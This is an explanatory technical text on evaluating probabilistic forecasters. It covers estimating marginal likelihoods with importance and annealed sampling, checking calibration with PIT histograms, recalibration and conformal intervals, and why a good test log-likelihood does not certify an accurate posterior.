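log p(D | θ) = log p(D) + log [p(θ | D) / p(θ)]

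and average both sides over the prior. The last term becomes minus the KL divergence.

The gap shrinks to about 0.02 with ten draws and 0.002 with a hundred. For large L, it is roughly the relative variance of the likelihoods (their variance divided by their squared mean) divided by 2L. The relative variance is only 0.36 here, but it grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. For fifty separate slopes with one such observation each, it is about 5.5 million, so a tester would need millions of draws to make the gap small.

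Importance weighting reduces the waste by drawing from a better-placed distribution q, called the proposal, and correcting for the change. Each draw gets the weight

w = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

and the average weight is again an unbiased estimate of p(D). With one draw, the log weight falls short by the KL divergence from q to the posterior. If q were the posterior itself, every weight would equal p(D) and a single draw would do.

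A proposal that is too narrow can give weights with infinite variance, even if it does well with a single draw. With one draw, N(0.5, 0.25), which has half the posterior's variance, gives an expected log weight of −1.612, better than the −1.669 of the wider N(0.5, 1). But its tails are so thin that a rare draw far from the centre gets an enormous weight, which makes the variance infinite. The weights from N(0.5, 1) are bounded, and averaging ten of them reduces the gap to the log marginal likelihood to about 0.008. The Pareto diagnostic, covered in a later section, detects heavy-tailed weights of this kind.

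### How loose the bound can be

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of estimate with exact values in *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes*. Their latent model has an encoder that turns a few observed points into a distribution over functions on a grid. A second network turns each sample from that distribution into a predicted curve. They trained the model on functions from Gaussian processes whose kernels they chose, so they could compute the exact predictive density. At test time the models were given zero to ten observed points, and each estimate used 5,000 samples.

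The table gives log-likelihoods, so higher is better. They must be averages per predicted point, because a single outcome from N(0, 1) already has an expected log density of −1.42. The Matérn-5/2 kernel produces fairly smooth curves, the noisy mixture adds wiggles at two scales, and the weakly periodic kernel produces curves that roughly repeat.

| Forecast | Matérn-5/2 | Noisy mixture | Weakly periodic |
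|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 1.22 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Latent convolutional model (lower bound) | −0.58 | −0.55 | −1.02 |
| Exact Gaussian process, correlations removed | −0.84 | −0.89 | −1.17 |
| Convolutional model without a latent variable | −0.88 | −0.92 | −1.19 |

The third row gives the best possible score for a forecast that treats the predicted points as independent. The latent model's lower bound is above it for all three kernels, so the model learned some of the dependence between points, however loose the bound is. On Matérn-5/2 tasks, the model gains at least 0.26 of the 2.06 nats that separate the independent forecast from the exact one.

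The remaining 1.80 nats are the KL divergence from the exact prediction to the model's plus the looseness of the bound, and the experiments don't separate the two. There is good reason to suspect that the looseness is large, because the estimate can never exceed the log density under the best of the 5,000 sampled curves. The exact forecast scores 1.22 by using the fact that neighbouring points nearly determine one another. To match that score, one of the sampled curves would have to pass very close to every target. Training tasks had 50 targets. If the test tasks did too, the gap of 1.80 nats per point comes to 90 nats per task, and a flawless latent model might still show much of it.

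Foong and colleagues also found that the estimates generally rose with the number of samples, L. For one version, trained with a variational objective on the weakly periodic kernel, the estimate still seemed to be rising at the largest L they tried. Importance weighting significantly raised the estimate for the variationally trained version of the convolutional model. The proposal was the encoder given both the observed points and the held-out outcomes, which is legitimate because the weights correct for the use of those outcomes. Importance weighting failed for models trained by maximising the plain estimate, whose encoders made poor proposals.

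When an attentive neural process, an older design, was trained with the variational objective, its encoder became deterministic, so every sample of z was the same and the likelihood estimate was exact. Comparing it with a model whose samples of z still vary means comparing an exact score with a lower bound, and the second model can look worse merely because it makes more use of its latent variable. Ranking two models by their lower bounds is no safer, since one bound may be looser than the other. Foong and colleagues therefore use the bounds mainly to show that a model outperforms models with exact scores.

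Other experiments have used far fewer samples, such as the 32 in *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization* (Wang, Federici and van Hoof, 2025). They justified this choice by plotting the estimate for 1 to 128 samples on four image datasets. The estimate had nearly levelled off, although it was still improving on Fashion-MNIST. They ran no such check on their regression tasks. A level curve is also weak evidence, because an estimate that depends on rare samples can stay flat for a long time before one is drawn.

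One regression result from Wang and colleagues shows how hard these log-likelihoods are to compare. On Matérn-5/2 tasks, the exact Gaussian process had an average log-likelihood of 0.821, and a latent model with an attention network had 0.995. No forecast can beat the exact one on average on the same outcomes, and neither can a lower bound on a forecast's log-likelihood, so the two numbers can't be measures of the same quantity. Wang and colleagues do say that the Gaussian process score uses the full covariance between points, while the neural process score adds up the log-likelihoods of points that are independent given z. That difference alone should not produce a score above the optimum, and until someone explains the discrepancy, the exact process's score is a poor upper limit for judging other models.

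### Approaching the posterior in small steps

Sampling from the prior fails when the prior and posterior are far apart. Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, instead moves from the prior to the posterior in many small steps. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes how to use it to estimate the marginal likelihood. The method uses a sequence of distributions proportional to p(θ) p(D | θ)^β, where the power β rises from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior.

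1. Draw θ from the prior and set the weight w to 1.
2. Raise β slightly, from β to β′, and multiply w by p(D | θ)^(β′ − β) at the current θ.
3. Move θ with a step of Markov chain Monte Carlo designed for the distribution at β′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1. The final w is the estimate of p(D).

The estimate is unbiased even if the chain never converges, because the whole path of θ values can be treated as a single importance-sampling draw. On average, its logarithm is therefore a lower bound on the log of the true value, as with the simpler estimates, and it approaches the log of the true value as the number of steps grows.

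Running the annealing in reverse gives an upper bound on log p(D). The reverse run starts from an exact posterior draw, lowers β back to 0, and divides by the same likelihood factors instead of multiplying. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(D), so the same inequality now makes the estimate of log p(D) too high on average. Bidirectional Monte Carlo runs both directions to bracket the true value.

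For the slope example, the expected results follow from the Gaussian formulas if every move is an exact draw and the powers are evenly spaced:

| Steps | Forward runs (lower bound) | Reverse runs (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.919 | −1.294 |
| 2 | −1.697 | −1.384 |
| 10 | −1.548 | −1.485 |
| 100 | −1.519 | −1.512 |

The true value is −1.516, and the width of the interval is 0.625 divided by the number of steps. With one step, the forward run just samples from the prior, and the reverse run is the harmonic mean estimator, which averages 1/p(D | θ) over posterior draws. This estimator has infinite variance even in this tiny example.

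By Markov's inequality, a single forward run overestimates log p(D) by more than b nats with probability below e^(−b), which is under 5% for three nats. The same bound applies to the probability that a reverse run underestimates it by more than b nats. If the two estimates agree to within a nat, both are very probably within a few nats of log p(D).

The method must start from an exact posterior draw. With simulated data, we can get one by drawing θ from the prior and then drawing a dataset D from the model with that θ. The pair (θ, D) has the same joint distribution as if we had drawn D first and then θ from its posterior, so the θ that generated the data is an exact posterior draw. For real data, the generating θ is unknown and may not exist. If we start from an approximate draw instead, the bound is no longer guaranteed, because a sampler that has missed an important peak can produce an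 "upper bound" below the true value.

Grosse and colleagues used the method to evaluate other estimators on a clustering model, a low-rank matrix factorization model, and a model that describes each data point by binary attributes. Each simulated dataset had 50 points in 25 dimensions, and the forward and reverse runs agreed to within 1 nat on every dataset. The target was a typical error below 10 nats.

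- Annealed importance sampling was the only method to reach the target on all three models. It took 1.6 seconds on the low-rank model, where no other method got there in up to 20 minutes, and 16.5 minutes on the attribute model.
- On the clustering model, sequential Monte Carlo, which adds the data one point at a time, was fastest, with an error of 4.6 nats after 9.7 seconds.
- Sampling from the prior gave values that were far too low and the harmonic mean gave values that were far too high. Neither improved noticeably over a hundredfold increase in running time.

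Combining 25 runs rarely fixed a poor estimator, so a few careful runs were a better use of time than many sloppy ones. The datasets were small, the implementations dated from 2015, and the ranking of estimators changed from model to model, which limits how widely the recommendation applies.

The same runs can also bound the error of a posterior approximation. The forward estimate falls short by at least the KL divergence from the distribution of its final θ to the exact posterior. In the slope example, the interval after ten steps is 0.063 nats wide, so this divergence is at most 0.063 nats.

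This suggests a way to investigate the 1.80 nats that the convolutional experiments left unexplained. A tester could sample z and outcomes from the trained model, run both directions on those outcomes, and measure how far the 5,000-sample estimate falls short. The result would be only a rough guide to the shortfall on curves from the Gaussian process, because no known z generated them.

### Upper bounds for real data

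In 2015, Grosse and colleagues knew of no accurate upper bound on the marginal likelihood for real data. They expected one to be difficult to obtain because, while a lower bound only requires finding regions where the posterior has mass, an upper bound also requires ruling out mass anywhere else.

Struski, Mazur and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Evidence and Estimating Log-Likelihood in VAE*, derived an upper bound that needs no posterior draw. Let X be the importance weight, or an average of several, and let Y be an independent copy of it. Then

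E[log X] ≤ log p(D) ≤ E[log X] + log E[Y/X]

Since X and Y are independent and E[Y] = p(D), the last term equals log p(D) + log E[1/X]. Jensen's inequality gives log E[1/X] ≥ −E[log X], so adding E[log X] to the last term gives at least log p(D), which proves the bound. If the weights follow a log-normal distribution, log p(D) is exactly in the middle of the interval.

In the slope example with prior sampling, averaging ten draws for each X gives an interval from about −1.535 to −1.495, centred almost exactly on the true value of −1.516. With a single draw for each X, the upper bound is infinite, because draws of θ far from the data make X so small that the average of 1/X diverges. Averaging at least two draws makes the bound finite.

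Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski (2025), in *Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap*, tightened both ends of the interval by using a higher-order Taylor expansion of the logarithm, again with only independent copies of the weight. However, the upper bound involves higher powers of 1/X. The next bound in their series needs the average of 1/X³ to exist, which in the slope example requires at least four draws in each X. They claim an advantage over earlier methods only where the weights meet conditions of this kind.

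Both bounds hold for exact expectations, but a tester has only a finite number of draws. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an estimated E[Y/X] is too low on average, so the estimated upper bound can fall below the truth. This is dangerous when the posterior has two equal, widely separated peaks and the proposal almost never reaches one of them. A thousand draws then give nearly constant weights of about half the true value, so the two bounds agree closely but are both about 0.69 nats too low. The error grows with more missing peaks, and nothing in the output reveals it. On real data, these bounds are useful for detecting noisy weights, but agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between forward and reverse runs from a true posterior draw.

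### The marginal likelihood as a record of forecasts

The marginal likelihood is more than a normalising constant, because it factors into predictions. For observations y₁ to yₙ,

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log density that the model assigns to the next observation given the earlier ones, which is the log score with its sign reversed. Suppose the slope example gets a second observation, again y = 1 at x = 1. The log density of the first observation under its forecast, N(0, 2), is −1.516, and that of the second under N(0.5, 1.5) is −1.205. Their sum, −2.721, is the joint log density of the two observations.

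The log densities of successive predictions add up to the same total whatever the order of the observations, so one can average over all orders. Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes pointed out in 2020 that the result is a form of cross-validation. The log marginal likelihood is the average log density when predicting one observation from none of the others, plus the average when predicting one from a single other, and so on up to predicting one from all the rest. This is the best argument for using it to choose between models, because it tests only predictions, uses all of the data, and needs no separate test set.

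The same identity shows that nearly all the sensitivity to the prior comes from the first forecast, which is made before the model is fitted to any data. Widening the prior variance of the slope from 100 to 10,000 lowers the first forecast's log density by 2.29 nats and changes the second's by less than 0.003.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022, in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, that this makes the marginal likelihood a poor guide to how well a trained model will predict. An extension of the slope example shows the problem. The true slope is 0.8 and the noise variance is 1. Model A has the right noise variance and a very wide prior on the slope, with variance 10,000. Model B has a sensible prior with variance 1 but assumes a noise variance of 1.5. On average, A predicts better than B after four observations at x = 1. The expected log marginal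 likelihood is nevertheless higher for B until there are about 120 observations, because A falls more than four nats behind early on and then gains only 0.036 nats per observation.

Lotfi and colleagues proposed the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms and scores only the forecasts made after some initial portion of the data. In the example, this would favour A almost at once. But the score then depends on which observations come first and how many the tester drops. Averaging over orders removes the first dependence and leaves cross-validation over the larger training sizes, which raises the question of why not simply use held-out data.

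One can also argue that the marginal likelihood gives the right answer in this example. Under A's prior, a slope between −1 and 1 has a probability of 0.8%, so a slope of 0.8 is evidence against A as its author stated it. I think each side is right about a different question, and the choice between them depends on whether anyone actually believes the prior.

The average log score, measured at the training size a forecaster will have in practice, is a more direct basis for choosing a forecaster than the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the appropriate measure for comparing scientific hypotheses whose priors someone is prepared to defend.

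Either use requires an estimate whose error is smaller than the difference between the models, and that difference can be small. On simulated data from the clustering model, Grosse and colleagues found that the two wrong models scored only 5.7 and 13.1 nats below the right one. Variational Bayes computes a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood in a fraction of a second, but on the clustering model this bound was about 15 nats too low even after many restarts. Restarting from the parameters that had generated the data did not help, so the error came from the approximation itself and more computation would not have removed it.

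## Checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies

Calibration, unlike an average score, has a target that the tester knows in advance. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside a model's 90% intervals, and the tester can check this just by counting.

### The probability integral transform

Let F be the predicted cumulative distribution for one case and y the outcome. The probability integral transform (PIT) is u = F(y), the predicted probability of a value no higher than y. In the slope example, the prediction at x = 1 was N(0.5, 1.5). An outcome of 2 is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, so its PIT value is 0.89.

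If y really comes from F, and F is continuous and strictly increasing, then u is uniform between 0 and 1:

P(u ≤ p) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p

This holds for every case, whatever the shape of its forecast, so a tester can combine PIT values from very different forecasts in one histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend 10 or 20 bars. The table shows how three common errors change a ten-bar histogram when forecasts and outcomes are both Gaussian.

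| Error in the forecast | Shape | Lowest bar | Middle two bars together | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard deviation half the true one | U | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Standard deviation twice the true one | Hump | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | Upward slope | 4% | 18% | 22% |

The histogram's shape is a clue, but it can mislead. Suppose the forecasts have the right spread, but their means are one standard deviation too high in half the cases and one too low in the other half. The lowest and highest bars then hold 20% of the observations each, which looks like overconfidence, but widening the forecasts would not correct the means.

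If a model returns only draws, the tester can check calibration by ranking the outcome among them. When the outcome and the draws come from the same continuous distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks among m draws. The range of ten draws from the correct distribution therefore contains the outcome 9 times in 11, or about 82% of the time.

### Coverage, calibration error and sharpness

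Coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. For the central 90% interval, it is the fraction of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95. With 1,000 independent test cases, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, condensed the comparison into one number. They choose levels p₁, …, pₘ, find the fraction p̂ⱼ of PIT values at or below each, and compute

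calibration error = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

with all weights wⱼ equal to 1 in their experiments. Even a perfect model gets a positive error on finite data. With levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 it averages 1.65/n for n test cases, or 0.033 for 50.

Neither number measures how useful a forecast is. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, and it doesn't depend on the outcomes. Testers usually measure it by the average width of the intervals or the average variance. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) points out that variance can be a poor guide, since it also depends on where the probability lies. A forecast with two narrow peaks far apart has a large variance even though its probability is concentrated.

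Gneiting and colleagues proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They illustrated why with a simulation of 10,000 cases, each with a number μ drawn from N(0, 1) and an outcome drawn from N(μ, 1). The ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts N(μ, 1). The "climatological" forecaster always predicts N(0, 2), the overall distribution of outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster predicts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The last forecaster, invented by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks one of three faulty predictions at random: N(μ + 0.5, 1), N(μ − 0.5, 1), or N(μ, 1.69).

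| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four PIT histograms look flat. Three are flat in theory, and the fourth, for Hamill's forecaster, deviates from uniformity by at most 0.0032 at any level. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, would need roughly 180,000 cases before a gap that small reached its 5% threshold. Comparing the average predicted distribution with the distribution of outcomes identifies two of the bad forecasters. The unfocused forecaster's average prediction, for example, has a variance of 2.5, against 2 for the outcomes. The climatological forecaster passes both checks, and only the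 width of its predictions and its scores show that it is bad.

### Right overall and wrong in each half

The same thing happens in regression when the noise varies and the model ignores it. Suppose the outcomes have mean 0, with a noise standard deviation of 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half. A model predicts the equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) for every input. This mixture is the overall distribution of outcomes, so the PIT histogram is flat and every interval has the right coverage averaged over all inputs.

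The model's 90% interval is ±3.85, but the correct interval is ±1.645 on the quiet half of the data and ±4.93 on the noisy half. On the quiet half, the model's interval is more than twice as wide as necessary and contains 99.99% of the outcomes. On the noisy half, it contains 80%, so it misses twice as often as a 90% interval should.

Sharpness reveals the problem here, because the model's intervals have an average width of 7.7, while the correct intervals average 6.6. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes any difference in sharpness between two calibrated forecasts entirely to the information they condition on. This model does not use the information about which half an input belongs to.

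Choosing the sharpest forecast with a flat histogram can favor a wrong forecast over the true distribution. Gneiting and colleagues give a general construction for such forecasts, and it works on this example. The forecast is an equal mixture of N(0, 9) and N(0, 3) on the noisy half, and an equal mixture of N(0, 3) and N(0, 1) on the quiet half. Its PIT values are exactly uniform, but its average predicted variance is 4, while the average noise variance is 5. The forecast is overconfident on the noisy half and underconfident on the quiet one, and the two errors cancel in the histogram.

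The principle holds for a stricter notion of calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if the outcomes of all cases given the same forecast follow that forecast. The expected score of an auto-calibrated forecaster is the average entropy of its forecasts, so the sharper of two such forecasters, meaning the one with lower average entropy, has the better score. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) develops this equivalence. The constant-mixture model is auto-calibrated because it always issues the same forecast and the outcomes follow it. Its expected log score is 2.15, compared with 1.97 for forecasts that use the true noise levels.

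### Splitting a score into parts

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to divide the Brier score into a calibration part, a resolution part and a part that no forecaster controls. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, do the same for the CRPS:

CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes. The other two terms come from replacing each forecast with the distribution of outcomes in the cases that received it. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score. Discrimination, another name for resolution, is how much better the new forecasts score than the overall distribution.

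The table applies this to the example with two noise levels. The last forecaster correctly identifies the noisy half, but its predicted standard deviation is only 50% of the true value in both halves.

| Forecast | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture everywhere | 1.195 | 0 | 0 | 1.195 |
| True noise level in each half | 1.128 | 0 | 0.067 | 1.195 |
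| Half the true standard deviation | 1.220 | 0.092 | 0.067 | 1.195 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst score, but it is a better starting point than the constant mixture because doubling its standard deviations gives the true distribution.

The replacement step breaks down with real models. If every forecast is different, each has only one outcome, so the replacement forecast is that outcome and gets zero, the best possible score. The decomposition then counts the entire original score as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by assuming that when one forecast leans towards higher values than another, the outcomes do too, which lets them pool information across similar forecasts. Their estimate of miscalibration therefore depends on this assumption. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the corresponding decomposition for the log score of yes-or-no forecasts.

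### From average to individual calibration

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, arrange the possible demands from weak to strong:

- Average calibration requires uniform PIT values over all inputs together.
- Group calibration requires them within each of several groups that the tester names in advance.
- Adversarial group calibration requires them within every group above some minimum size.
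- Individual calibration requires them at every single input.

The constant mixture is calibrated on average but fails when the tester checks calibration within each half. For an ordinary forecaster, individual calibration means predicting the true distribution at each input.

Auto-calibration is hard to place on this ladder because it groups cases by their forecast and ignores the inputs, so the constant mixture would pass any test of it. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, identify it as the strongest notion that uses only forecasts and outcomes, but consider it "very difficult, if not impossible" to check in regression. One attempt uses kernel tests, which compare pairs of a forecast and its real outcome with pairs of a forecast and a draw from it. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) extends these tests to forecasts whose density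 is known only up to a normalising constant.

No finite dataset can verify individual calibration without further assumptions. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a test accepts a forecaster with some probability, there is another data-generating distribution under which the forecaster is badly wrong at essentially every input and the test accepts it at least as often. For example, the outcome at each input could be drawn at random once and then fixed, so that the right forecast is one exact value. With continuous inputs, no input appears twice in the data, so the dataset looks just like one with real noise. Only an assumption such as smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs have similar outcome distributions, rules out this case.

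Finite data do allow a test of coverage in specified groups. If coverage in a group is 80% when it should be 90%, the gap is more than three standard errors with a hundred cases. It is hard to know which groups to test, especially when there are many inputs and few of them matter.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, use a classifier to search for inputs where coverage is not 90%. They label each test case 1 if its outcome fell inside the 90% interval and 0 otherwise, then train the classifier to predict the label from the inputs. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can have a better expected score than always predicting 0.9. On cases not used for training, the classifier's expected advantage over that constant prediction is a lower bound on the error in coverage. One version of their metric estimates the average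 absolute gap between the coverage at an input and 90%. For the constant mixture, this gap is 10 percentage points.

One test of the classifier method used simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. Intervals of constant width had a true average coverage gap of 0.098. On 1,500 test cases, the classifier method estimated a gap of 0.091 for these intervals and −0.005 for intervals that were correct at every input. A common metric that clusters the inputs into groups gave 0.016 for the constant-width intervals and 0.014 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish them. Another metric, which searches for the slice of input space with the worst coverage, wrongly flagged the correct intervals.

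A large estimate is strong evidence of a problem, but a small one may only mean the classifier was too weak. On eight real datasets, methods recovered on average between 34% (clustering) and 73% (TabICL) of the largest detected gap.

### Recalibration after training

Kuleshov and colleagues adapted to regression a method for recalibrating classifiers. They compute PIT values on held-out cases and let R(p) be the fraction at or below p. They then replace each later forecast CDF F(y) with R(F(y)). If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fell below their predicted 95% quantiles, the method treats the 95% quantiles of later forecasts as 80% quantiles. In practice, they fit R as a smooth or stepwise non-decreasing curve.

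This lowered the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian neural network on all eight small datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. It helped Bayesian linear regression on six of the eight. The smallest dataset had 194 examples, a quarter of them used for testing, so part of the remaining error must be noise.

In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) object that the procedure can make almost any forecast look perfectly calibrated. In their example, the outcomes come from N(0, 1), and each forecast is a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 with scale |z|, where z is drawn independently from N(0, 1). The ratio of two independent standard normals follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform even though the forecast widths are random and unrelated to the outcomes.

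In the example with two noise levels, a recalibrated model can have zero calibration error even if it swaps the two levels. Suppose it originally predicts N(0, 9) on the quiet half and N(0, 1) on the noisy half. After recalibration, its 90% intervals are ±11.5 on the quiet half and ±3.8 on the noisy half. They cover 100% and 80% of outcomes, which averages to 90%.

Levi and colleagues propose sorting the cases by predicted standard deviation, dividing them into bins, and comparing the predicted spread with the actual error in each. Here the predicted standard deviations are 6.4 and 2.1 and the actual ones are 1 and 3, so the model clearly overestimates the spread in one bin and underestimates it in the other. A model that predicts the same spread everywhere can still pass this check, so they also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary. To correct the model, they multiply all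 standard deviations by one constant, chosen for the best log score. In their experiments, this did about as well as the more flexible method.

*CRUDE* (2020) adds that Kuleshov's method needs an invertible calibration curve, which overconfident models often lack. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) trains the extra model on the whole predicted distribution, and aims for the stronger property of auto-calibration, which it calls "distribution calibration".

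All these kinds of recalibration use only the forecast, so they can't restore information about the inputs that the forecast has lost. For predicted means, *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) shows that the recalibrated means converge to the true ones under structural assumptions about the original model. Resin and colleagues warn against techniques that make forecasts appear calibrated in one sense but leave them far from auto-calibrated.

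### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives up on the full distribution and guarantees the coverage of an interval. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version:

1. Fit any regression model on part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute errors of its predictions on the n remaining cases.
3. Take the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and use it as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

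With 99 remaining cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that the order of the 100 cases carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't assume that the model is good, so the guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate model, though its intervals will be very wide.

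The guarantee holds on average over new cases and over draws of the 99 errors. Across different sets of 99, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen interval. All of the misses could fall on one side of it, and Landsgesell and colleagues caution that this marginal coverage is not directly linked to a flat PIT histogram.

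In the example with two noise levels, if the model correctly predicts a mean of 0, split conformal prediction gives the same ±3.85 interval as the constant mixture, with the same 80% coverage on the noisy half. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose 95% intervals never contain the true value for patients under 25. The conformal guarantee permits this if coverage among older patients is high enough to keep the overall rate at 95%. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee coverage at each input for every distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no probability mass of its own.

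Barber and colleagues then asked only for correct coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough to guarantee this. For 95% coverage in every tenth of the population, that means 99.5% intervals for everybody. Their main theorem shows that no method with such a guarantee can do essentially better. In the example, 90% coverage in every half of the population requires intervals of ±4.93 everywhere, which is right for the noisy half and three times too wide for the other half.

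Intervals that adapt to the input can still do much better in practice, though this can't be guaranteed. Conformalised quantile regression starts from predicted quantiles, which already vary with the input, and shifts them until the marginal coverage is right. In a benchmark on 12 real datasets, Braun and colleagues found that methods designed for coverage at each input had the smallest coverage gaps, though their prediction sets were often larger.

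### Calibration and the quality of inference

The checks in this section compare forecasts with real outcomes, so they test agreement with the data-generating distribution. Even the exact Bayesian prediction can fail them. In the slope example with a real slope of 0.8, the exact prediction's 90% interval at x = 1 contains 94.6% of outcomes, while the interval from the lucky guess N(0.8, 1) contains exactly 90%. The exact prediction is calibrated only on average over slopes drawn from the prior. Simulation-based tests of parameter posteriors also use this property.

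Recalibration removes the indirect evidence of error that miscalibration provides. Suppose a model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 4, and it has seen 100 observations at x = 1. The exact posterior for the slope has a variance of about 0.0099, while a faulty method returns the same mean with a variance of 0.0001. Noise accounts for most of the predictive variance, which is 1.0099 for the exact posterior and 1.0001 for the faulty one, so both 90% intervals cover about 59% of outcomes. Recalibration roughly doubles the width of both intervals, which brings their coverage to 90% and hides the wrong noise variance. The two sets of predictions are then practically identical, but the faulty method's posterior for the slope is still a tenth as wide as the exact one.

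## Why a good test score does not certify the posterior

An approximate posterior can have a higher test log-likelihood than another and still be less accurate, even in linear regression models where the exact posterior is Gaussian and easy to compute. Yet developers of approximate inference methods often compare them by test log-likelihood and treat a higher value as evidence of a more accurate posterior. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) cites 16 papers that do so. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses held-out log-likelihood to evaluate a new sampler's draws from a neural network's posterior.

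### Three straight-line models

In their simplest example, Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 inputs x from N(0, 1) and outcomes from N(x, 1 + log(1 + eˣ)), so the true slope is 1 and the noise variance grows with x, averaging about 1.8. Their model is a line with unknown slope and intercept and a noise variance fixed at 1, so it is misspecified. A variational approximation that treats the slope and intercept as independent with equal variances came very close to the exact posterior. They then kept its mean and multiplied its variance by factors of up to 30. The wider approximations were further from the exact posterior but had higher test log-likelihoods on 10,000 new cases.

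The exact 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07], while the best-scoring approximation gives [−0.29, 1.99]. An analyst would conclude from the exact posterior that x affects y, but could not conclude this from the approximation, because its interval includes zero.

The wide approximation scores well because the model leaves out some of the noise. The approximation's extra uncertainty about the line adds roughly 0.7 to the predictive variance on average, which raises it from about 1 to 1.7, close to the true variance of 1.8.

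In that example the experimenters widened the posterior on purpose, but ordinary tuning can do the same. SWAG runs a gradient-based optimiser at a learning rate high enough to keep it moving around the optimum, then fits a Gaussian to the points it visits. Users have to choose the final learning rate and may be inclined to pick the one with the best held-out performance. Deshpande and colleagues drew 500 observations from y = −2x − 1 + x² + noise, fitted a straight line, and tried five rates from 0.001 to 10. Of the five, the rate of 10 had the highest test log-likelihood but gave the worst approximation to the exact posterior. Its 95% interval for the slope is [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact interval is [−1.96, −1.79]. Rates of 12, 15 and 20 gave even worse approximations, yet still had higher test log-likelihoods than every rate below 10.

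An approximation can score higher than the exact posterior even when the model is correctly specified. In the last example, ten observations come from a line with slope −2, intercept −1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and the model is a line with the same noise level. Two approximations, with 4 and 5 times the variance of the variational fit, scored higher than the exact posterior on 10,000 new cases, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap with the exact posterior's. Widening the approximation further eventually lowered the score.

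### Why the score and the posterior disagree

"Quality" can mean closeness to the data-generating distribution, to the exact posterior predictive distribution, or to the exact posterior over parameters. The test log-likelihood measures only the first. Deshpande and colleagues argue that scoring several outcomes jointly would not remove the problem, because a joint score on real data also measures closeness to the data.

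The slope example, with its single observation y = 1 at x = 1, shows how the exact posterior can lose under a correct model. The exact posterior is N(0.5, 0.5). Suppose an approximation returns the right mean but some other variance s. If the true slope is θ, its expected log score on new outcomes at x = 1 is best when

s = (θ − 0.5)²

which is the squared error of the posterior mean. For a true slope of 0.8, the best-scoring variance is 0.09, so a method that is far too confident beats exact inference. For a true slope of 2 it is 2.25, and a method that is far too vague wins. The exact variance of 0.5 is best in neither case, because it reflects what one observation can establish about the slope, and the test outcomes depend on what the slope really is.

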